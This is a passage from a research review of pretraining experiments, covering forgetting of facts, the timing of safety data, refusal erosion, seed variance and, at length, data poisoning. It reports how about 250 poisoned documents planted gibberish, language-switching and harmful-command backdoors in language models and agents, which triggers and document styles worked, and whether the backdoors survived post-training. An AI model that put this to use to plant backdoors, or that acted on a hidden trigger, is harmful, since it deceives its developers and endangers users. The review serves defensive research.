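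After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the missing words in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came directly from the passages, some paraphrased them, and others required combining several facts. Measuring after every step makes the evidence unusually direct, because ordinary variation between runs could not plausibly explain the probability of an invented fact jumping within a few steps of the model training on it and then falling back.

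Each exposure to a fact raised the probability the model assigned to it, and the model then gradually lost part of that gain. Ten identical copies produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but the gain from the copies faded faster, so the two were about equal by the end.

The 7B model gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the 1B model, even when both started from the same learning rate. Training on more text beforehand did not increase the gain. The immediate gain therefore depends on model size (N) but apparently not on the amount of training data (D).

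To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues measured R, the share of the original gain that remained t steps after its peak. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For identical copies in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 on the sentences taken directly from the passages. The model therefore lost about a quarter of its original gain between 100 and 1,000 steps after the peak, and it would lose another quarter by 10,000 steps after the peak.

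Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of when the gain disappears. For the same sentences and checkpoint, this is after about 105 billion tokens for the 7B model and 40 billion for the 1B model. The smaller model's higher learning rate may explain some of the difference. Both estimates extend far beyond the data, since the researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion. Still, the 1B estimate is consistent with the Hubble timing runs, in which a 1B model showed no memorization of passages that had last appeared 75 billion tokens earlier.

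Chang and colleagues infer that a model may never learn a rare fact if it forgets each exposure before the next one. This would help explain why models do poorly on obscure subjects no matter how long they train.

### Many experiments in one run

Some questions need a full training run, because the change has to be present from the start. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute per question by putting ten experiments into one run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which were changed by the experiments. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same changes. The original OLMo 2 model served as the unchanged comparison, and the retrained 1.5B model followed its learning rate for 90,000 of the 100,000 steps.

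Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, including one on poisoned data, and all five reproduced the main findings. For example, including test questions in the training data 4 times inflated the model's score on them by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times inflated it by 19. The model also completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, although none had appeared in that exact form in its training data.

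Another experiment adjusted the data during the run. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts, then changed how often those facts would appear so that the probability would follow a planned path. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another. Interference from experiment B on experiment A is the result of A with B present, minus the result of A alone. Measuring this with full runs would take all the compute that sharing was meant to save. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead test for it before the main run by continuing training from an existing checkpoint, a method they call continual pretraining dependence testing. They found negligible interference among their ten experiments. The method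 also detected known dependencies between standard benchmarks, so it can detect interference.

A short continuation could still miss an effect that builds up over 210 billion tokens. The successful replications offer some reassurance, but reproducing a general pattern is a less strict test than reproducing a number. Experiments aimed at the same behavior, such as two sources of refusal examples, would probably interfere with each other more than the mostly unrelated experiments in this study.

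### When to add safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared four schedules for adding safety material to the pretraining of a 1.7B model on 600 billion tokens. The material began immediately, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until it began, the model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, the researchers also inserted a marker into harmful text so the model would learn to predict the marker when text was becoming harmful. A search method called SafeBeam can then discard continuations that make the marker likely.

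With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting at 20% or 60% also worked best after instruction training. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, possibly because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant.

The findings are less clear for models later fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, a step that can weaken refusals. The paper's summary favors starting after 20% to 60% of training, but the caption to the relevant results favors starting immediately or at 20%. Both include 20%, so that is the safest reading.

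Early safety material did not seem to hurt general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% when the material started immediately and 35.6% when it started at 60%. The gap was wider on the trivia test, 12.7% against 5.8%.

However, the schedules differ in the amount of safety material as well as its timing, because an immediate start changes the data for the whole run and a start at 60% changes it for only the last 40%. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount would require giving every model the same amount of safety text at different points. The error bars cover repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training runs. The study also used only one model size, so it can't show whether the best starting point changes with scale.

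### The last data before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) kept the amount of later training text constant and changed its content. They started six branches from one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at 49 billion tokens and trained each on 500 million more, about 1% of the training so far. Two branches used different kinds of web text, and the other four each used one of the following: discussions of values and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

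All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same preference training for helpfulness. After fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Preference training then eroded these refusals, but by different amounts. Lu and colleagues measured

erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after preference training.

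The table shows the erosion, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests. The two columns on the right come from a separate test in which the model trained on web and safety text in opposite orders.

| Test | Web text only | Safety text only | Web, then safety | Safety, then web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

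Safety text reduced the average erosion from 32.2 points to 24.0, and the order test suggests it had to come last. Most of the other texts gave little or no consistent protection, though the synthetic educational material helped on some tests. The safety branch also kept more of its refusals when the researchers replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic.

Keeping more refusals didn't clearly make the model less harmful. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and the two models' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness as scored by a classifier.

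The effect faded when the branches started later. The same 500 million tokens reduced erosion by 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. By 4 trillion tokens, the models refused almost every AdvBench request even after preference training, so there was less erosion to prevent. But the effect also faded at the 49-billion-token checkpoint when the final text was cut. It was still clear with 50 million tokens and almost vanished with 5 million. A finished model would therefore probably need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text to gain the same protection.

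Lu and colleagues repeated the web and safety branches on Pythia 1B, starting from step 24,000. Average erosion was 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text, so the result isn't specific to OLMo. In both families, the three seeds covered only the stages after pretraining. Each branch's final stretch of pretraining seems to have been run only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between branches. Both models have about 1 billion parameters, so the effect of size is unknown.

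### Late changes, comparison runs and compute

Partial reruns usually change text near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The forgetting rates that Chang and colleagues measured show why this matters. These are the values of a for identical copies in the 7B model:

| Learning rate | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
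| Same constant rate at each checkpoint | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Under the original schedule, the model seems to forget more slowly late in training. This advantage disappears when the learning rate is the same at every checkpoint. The constant-rate runs used smaller batches, so values are comparable only within a row.

The pronoun reruns came even later in training. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, it is about 19% of the peak when the last 21% of training begins and 11% when the last 7% begins. Each update then changes the model less, which could make a late intervention look weak. But there is also little training left to undo the intervention's effect, which could make it look strong. Multiplying the effect of a 7% rerun by 14 would therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of changing the whole corpus.

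The comparison run is another weak point, because small differences in how graphics chips order their calculations can make two runs diverge even with identical data and settings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that complete reruns from the same seed agreed only slightly more than runs from different seeds on which prompts broke them. A rerun of the last 7% has much less time to diverge, but the difference may not be zero. The best control is a second rerun from the same checkpoint, on the same machines, with the original text. Repeating both versions a few times would show whether changing the text has a larger effect than ordinary variation between runs.

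Such controls take little compute for small models. By the 6ND estimate, the five pronoun reruns took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a tenth of the compute for complete runs at the same four sizes. Adding an unchanged rerun for each would bring this to a fifth. Rerunning the last 7% of the 12B model would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, nearly as much as the five pronoun reruns combined, and its control would take the same amount again. That is a lot of compute for one more model size, but only the 6.9B model's preference reversed, and without a larger model it is unclear whether that reversal is part of a trend.

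## Models trained from scratch to test data poisoning

Partial reruns show how a model reacts to a change in its data at a chosen point in training, but an attacker who plants harmful text on the web can't control where in a training run it will end up. Attackers usually use these poisoned documents to install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. To test the threat realistically, researchers have to scatter a known number of poisoned documents over a whole training run and compare the result with a model trained without them. None of the standard public suites contains known poisoned documents, so the test requires training new models.

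### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model size and data. Each run's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three seeds for each number of poisoned documents, they trained nine models per combination, or 72 in total. By the 6ND estimate, each of the nine 13B runs takes about 2 × 10²² operations, as many as the largest Pythia model.

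The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The behavior is crude, but researchers can measure it in a base model at any point in training. They can measure a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, because a base model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 with the trigger means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

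The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is a small share of each model's data, as the table shows.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Share that is poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 10 | 6B | 0.0070% |
| 600M | 20 | 12B | 0.0035% |
| 600M | 40 | 24B | 0.0018% |
| 2B | 10 | 20B | 0.0021% |
| 2B | 20 | 40B | 0.0011% |
| 2B | 40 | 80B | 0.0005% |
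| 7B | 20 | 140B | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 20 | 260B | 0.00016% |

Poisoning the 13B model took no more than 250 documents. It would have taken about 5,400 to match the 600M model at 20 tokens per parameter if the outcome depended on the poisoned share of the training data.

The four models trained on 20 tokens per parameter form a compute-optimal suite, in which model size and training text both grow about 22-fold. If the backdoor is equally strong in all four, size and extra text may both have no effect, or larger models may learn the backdoor from fewer examples while the extra clean text weakens it by a similar amount. The runs with half and double the tokens partly separate these explanations because they vary the amount of text by a factor of four at a fixed size. They also allow a rough comparison of size alone, because the 600M model with double the text and the 2B model with half processed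 similar amounts (24 and 20 billion tokens). The backdoor was about equally strong in all of these runs, so neither factor seems to matter much at small sizes. Nobody has run the same check at 7B or 13B, and a fourfold range of text is much narrower than a 22-fold one.

The three doses are also far apart, so the number of documents needed could have risen from just over 100 at 600M to just under 250 at 13B without changing any of the final outcomes. The training curves are a finer check. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor throughout each run, and models of different sizes learned it after a similar number of poisoned documents. The curves for different sizes matched more closely with 500 poisoned documents than with 250, so "near-constant" is a fair description.

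Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant while a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant them. Their experiment gives good evidence that the number stays constant. Whether a larger corpus makes planting documents easier depends on how well developers filter their data, which the experiment didn't test.

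### Reruns on Pythia 6.9B

Souly and colleagues checked the result on a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B from its halfway checkpoint, with the original optimizer state, and varied the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had processed, regardless of their share.

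The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned sequences when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however much poison each update contains. Another test fits this idea. They trained the model on fully poisoned batches starting from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, with the same learning rate, and about four batches were enough each time. Four batches hold 4,096 sequences, 16 times the 250 documents in the main experiment, but 250 documents scattered over a full run probably affect close to 250 separate updates. The comparison is rough because the backdoors differ, but counting poisoned updates may be more accurate than counting documents.

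The researchers also searched for a formula that fits the Pythia results and found

success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^b),

where b appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches. This gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The amount of clean text doesn't appear in the formula at all. In similar fits for models poisoned during fine-tuning, it barely matters: for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hundred times more clean data would add only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

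When the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the poison, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison. They compared only three ways of spreading it, so they draw no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. In a run poisoned near the end of training, the backdoor's success fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. But 1,700 steps is only about 1% of Pythia's full run, so it is unclear how much of a backdoor learned early in training would remain at the end.

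Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the damage, because the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard benchmarks. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this soon faded during clean training, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

### Number or percentage?

Earlier work had expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-style models at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and usually poisoned 0.1% of the data. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the same percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens, so the results can't show which of the two matters.

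The distinction becomes important when the corpus grows. In Souly's experiment, 0.1% of the 13B model's data would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times the 420,000 that were enough. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. That is only 2.4 times Souly's figure, so the two studies are much closer than their headline percentages suggest. Bordt and Pawelczyk included the same backdoor among the ten experiments in their OLMo 2 run, at 0.01% of the data, or about 21 million tokens. Their model behaved much like the original when the trigger was absent.

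In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who posts biased claims in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimate about a 0.13% chance that a comment gets from a sampled web page into a training corpus. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, text extraction keeps 72% of those comments, and filtering then keeps only 5.5% of the remaining pages.

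Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favored one company over a rival and used no trigger. They scored each model by how often it preferred the favored company in new comparisons. They fixed the percentage of poison at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%, so the number of poisoned tokens grew 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

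At 0.001%, the effect on the base model grew from 3.0 points at 65M to 11.2 at 1.3B. That could be because of size or because of the larger number of poisoned tokens. Pairing models at different percentages makes it possible to compare them at nearly the same number:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Effect (points) | Larger model | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.27 million | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 |
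| About 0.56 million | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 |

In each row, the larger model processed about ten times as much text as the smaller one, so the poisoned share was about a tenth as large. The effects are still similar in three of the four rows. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect much better than the percentage does, even for a preference shift that doesn't involve triggers. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the effect levels off around 20 points.

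### Why does dilution weaken memorization?

These results seem to contradict the Hubble experiments, in which Wei and colleagues found that models memorized text less well when it appeared the same number of times in a larger training set. If more training text weakens memorization, it should presumably weaken a backdoor too.

Part of the explanation may be the number of repetitions. All 250 poisoned documents train the same simple association, so the closest comparison in Hubble is a passage with 256 copies. With that many copies, detection was almost perfect even in the longer runs, and a measure near its maximum can't show much dilution. The gibberish test has a similar limitation, since a somewhat weaker backdoor would still produce gibberish.

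Another difference is that a model can learn to produce gibberish without remembering any particular document, but to recite a passage it has to get a long series of specific tokens right.

Model size probably also explains some of the disagreement. Hubble's test of dilution holds size constant, whereas in Souly's main comparison larger models were trained on more text. The larger Hubble models memorized more from the same number of copies, and a similar advantage could have offset much of the dilution in Souly's larger models. Size can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Souly's runs with half and double the text showed little dilution at a fixed size.

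*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* offers a mathematical view of when dilution should help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model instead of backdoors. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean OLMo-style models on clean text and found that, for a share ε of poison,

perplexity with poison / perplexity without poison − 1 ≈ C × ε^a.

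The measured exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted during training. Both a and C increased with model size when the researchers compared models at a training length based on Kaplan's scaling law. A simple theory predicts that a should be 2. In that theory, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with ε². Halving the poison would then cut the damage by three quarters.

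To explain this, Halder and colleagues analyzed a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The chance of an example exceeding a value u falls as u^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner limits the influence of any one example to a level τ. A low limit discards useful information, while a high one gives poison more influence. The best compromise depends on how much data there is for each feature:

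- With few examples per feature, the damage is roughly K₁τ^(−q) + K₂ετ². Choosing the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- With many examples per feature, the damage is roughly (K₃τ^(−(q−1)) + K₄ετ)², and the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so halving the poison reduces the damage by 29% when data is scarce and by 50% when it is plentiful. One poisoned example can dominate the feature it affects when there are few clean examples to outweigh it, but plentiful clean data dilutes the poison everywhere.

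A trigger resembles the scarce case, since it hardly ever appears in clean text. Adding clean text therefore adds almost no examples in which the trigger has no effect. This would help explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but it is only an analogy. Halder and colleagues didn't measure backdoors, and they present the link between their linear model and language models as a hypothesis. Hubble's invented biographies don't appear in clean text either, but dilution still weakened the models' memory of them.

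Because backdoors fade during clean training, a constant number of poisoned documents must stop being enough once the run is long enough. If 250 documents are spread too thinly, the model should forget more of the backdoor between documents than it learns from each one. The clearest test would be to put backdoors and memorization passages into the same two runs, one much longer than the other, at doses close to the smallest that work.

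### What survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining threatens users of finished assistants only if it survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues gave their models supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, then preference training. Three of the four planted behaviors still had a measurable effect afterward: producing gibberish, revealing the text of a private prompt, and favoring a product or a false claim. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not survive in a usable form. The trigger still affected the 7B model's output, but the answers were incoherent.

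By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. They installed the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may have a stronger effect than poisoned documents scattered through the pretraining data.

Souly and colleagues ran only a simplified test of whether backdoors survive later training. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. Removing the backdoor was easier here than it would be in real post-training, because the examples directly opposed the planted behavior and real developers don't know what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic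 safety training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behavior, a backdoor that makes an agent issue a harmful command, from pretraining through post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. Post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

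The researchers tested two triggers, one that can occur in ordinary work and one that normally doesn't, and two styles of poisoned document. With three seeds for each combination, this took 36 poisoned models and roughly 34,000 GPU-hours of pretraining. The table shows results for the more effective document style. An attack counts as successful if the harmful command appears in at least one of 32 attempts, except in the last column, which gives the rate per attempt. The ranges cover the three seeds.

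| Size | Ordinary trigger, after fine-tuning | Ordinary trigger, final model | Rare trigger, final model | Ordinary trigger, final model, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.2% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 55.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.9% |
| 4B | 92.0% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 50.9% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes rare behavior look common, because a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 27% chance of at least one success. But the rate per attempt also rises steeply with size. The number and share of poisoned documents can't explain this trend, since both were the same at all three sizes. The ranges are wide at 1.7B, and all sizes used the same peak learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others. With the less effective document style, the final success rate was 3.2% at 4B for the ordinary trigger and almost zero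 at every size for the rare one.

Clean models never issued the harmful command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The poisoned models' general test scores were within a point of the clean models' at every size. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because filtering is unlikely to remove every poisoned document.

### Larger models keep less propaganda but more of a backdoor

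Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety data and measured how much of the planted preference remained. The table gives the effect in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Size | 0.001% poison, base | 0.001% poison, fine-tuned | 0.1% poison, base | 0.1% poison, fine-tuned | Share kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
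| 65M | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest dose, the two largest models kept much less of the effect than the smallest, even though their training data contained far more poisoned tokens. At a dose of 0.001%, the share kept also fell with model size, but the remaining effect had no clear trend. The scores come from 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little.

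The disagreement with Hu and colleagues is probably due mainly to the planted behaviors. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change how a model compares companies, because such conversations include comparisons and recommendations. But clean post-training data doesn't pair the backdoor's trigger with a safe response, so it provides little training signal against the harmful command. If larger models learn both the planted rule and the fine-tuning data more thoroughly, propaganda could fade with size while a backdoor gets stronger.

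Graf and colleagues could compare the same preference before and after fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues couldn't, because a base model hasn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive tasks. The success rate at 4B rose from 30% in the base model to 92% after supervised fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. The training stages after supervised fine-tuning changed the success rate little at any size. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better during pretraining, kept more of it, or become more capable of acting on it.

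Planted opinions may persist in larger models. In a study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that false claims and product preferences still had a measurable effect after post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The effect may be small, however, and the two studies used different post-training data.

### How far the number 250 carries

The 250-document figure applies to a simple behavior in base models, and some evidence suggests that more complex behaviors need more poison. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the final agents never issued the harmful command at any size tested. These were single runs, and it's unclear from the results whether the models never learned the backdoor or lost it during post-training. Souly and colleagues don't claim that backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training, although Hu and colleagues cite their study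 as evidence for this.

Other low-dose runs show how noisy this evidence is. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B and 0.8% for the 4B, each trained on 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. The 1.7B result is more than twice the best of three seeds trained at that size on a larger corpus with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains this pattern, so chance variation between runs is the most likely cause. Reliably estimating how many documents are needed to poison an agent would require several seeds at each dose.

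The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters for the gibberish backdoor, 7 billion for backdoors tracked through preference training, and 4 billion for agents. Hu and colleagues found no sign of the success rate leveling off by 4B, except with the ordinary trigger, where it was already close to 100%. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their pipeline had no midtraining. The decay in the Pythia reruns suggests that midtraining on poison-free data could weaken a backdoor.

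## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned 1.7B agent three times with different random seeds, and the attack's success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Most controlled suites contain only one run of each size, so a researcher comparing two sizes can't see variation between seeds and may mistake it for an effect of scale.

### What a seed fixes

*Physics of Language Models* reports on 1.3B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly when the seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. It still varied substantially when only the initial weights differed.

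*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the effects of initial weights and data order in 300M models trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but either change alone seems enough to produce most of the variation.

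Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model, because graphics chips don't always do their calculations in the same order. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found that image classifiers trained from the same initial weights on the same batches still ended up different.

### Twenty-five runs of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base 25 times to distinguish facts about one trained model from facts about the procedure that produced it. They also proposed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for estimating how far an average result might change with other seeds and other test questions:

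1. Score every model on every question, and put the scores in a table with one row per seed and one column per question.
2. Draw 25 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Average the scores in the new table.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the averages shows the uncertainty.

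To test a treatment applied to each of the 25 models, the researcher uses the same draws for the treated and untreated versions. This paired comparison cancels out much of the variation between seeds. If the treated models come from separate training runs, the researcher has to draw their seeds separately. With a single run per size, as in most of Pythia, the researcher has no set of seeds to draw from in step 2.

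Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly a model links female pronouns to an occupation and the actual share of women in it. The 25 models were about equally accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

The researchers then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (paired test, p = 0.001), but the treated models' scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the untreated range. Someone who compared one treated model with one untreated model from a different run could easily have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

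They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. These models averaged 0.19, but the improvement over 0.26 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If they had ignored the uncertainty from having only 60 occupations, the improvement would have appeared significant (p = 0.005).

The pronoun reruns on Pythia were also paired comparisons, because each changed model started from a checkpoint of the unchanged one. This makes them more informative than comparisons of unrelated runs. But each model size had only one pair for a given rerun length, and in the BERT study the treatment reduced bias for most but not all seeds.

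### Fifty runs of the small Pythia models

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to Pythia, which let them compare ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. On tasks that the models could do better than chance, larger models were consistently more accurate. Accuracy at each size varied little between seeds, and the gap in average accuracy between sizes was generally larger than this variation. The main phases of training also came at similar steps.

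The models' individual answers agreed much less than their scores did, and models with nearly equal scores often got different questions right. The researchers measured agreement between answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were clear outliers. Their loss jumped during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identified the same two runs by how much their predictions differed from those of the other seeds.

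The outliers' weight statistics began to depart from the normal course of training long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from these statistics, so the method would save little compute.

Two bad runs out of ten at 410M are too few to estimate the risk of a bad run for the larger Pythia models, which have only one standard run each. They are still a good reason to check a model's loss log for sudden jumps before treating its score as typical.

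*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that DataDecide's 1B models vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0125 in loss and about 0.6 percentage points in average benchmark accuracy. From 2.8B to 12B, Pythia's loss falls by 0.138 and its average accuracy rises by 4.9 points. The tests and corpora differ between the two suites, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

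Small changes in bias scores are less trustworthy. Van der Wal and colleagues found wide variation between seeds on their gender-bias tests, which they attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. I wouldn't try to explain the 1.6-point drop in Pythia's average CrowS-Pairs score from 6.9B to 12B, because neither size has a second run.

### Do larger models become more alike?

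Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. For two models p and q, they measured

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the models agree exactly, and it grows as their predictions differ.

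The models changed little until about step 16, then quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged because each began to use context in its own way, though their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones finished about as different from one another as they had started.

Agreement was highest for common words and for function words such as "the". For rare words, models could disagree more at the end of training than before it began. The five seeds compared included seed 3, one of the 410M outliers, which probably made the 410M models look less alike than they normally are. The tendency for larger models to converge may therefore be somewhat stronger than measured.

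Broad averages are much more stable across seeds. Michaelov and colleagues trained three kinds of network for 4,000 steps, with six seeds each. From step 80 onward, any two models' log-probabilities for a large set of words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models were different kinds of network. Relying on one run is probably safer when studying how models predict ordinary words than when studying which questions they answer correctly.

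### Which prompts break a safety-trained model

The models in these studies had no safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* uses DataDecide's 1B models to test whether repeated runs also differ after safety training. The researchers took three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes and put every base model through the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models.

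Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals) 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of answers that were not refusals, then calculated the correlation of these shares between pairs of models. Twenty answers give only a noisy estimate of a share, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. They corrected for this with

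corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistently each model's own answers rank the prompts.

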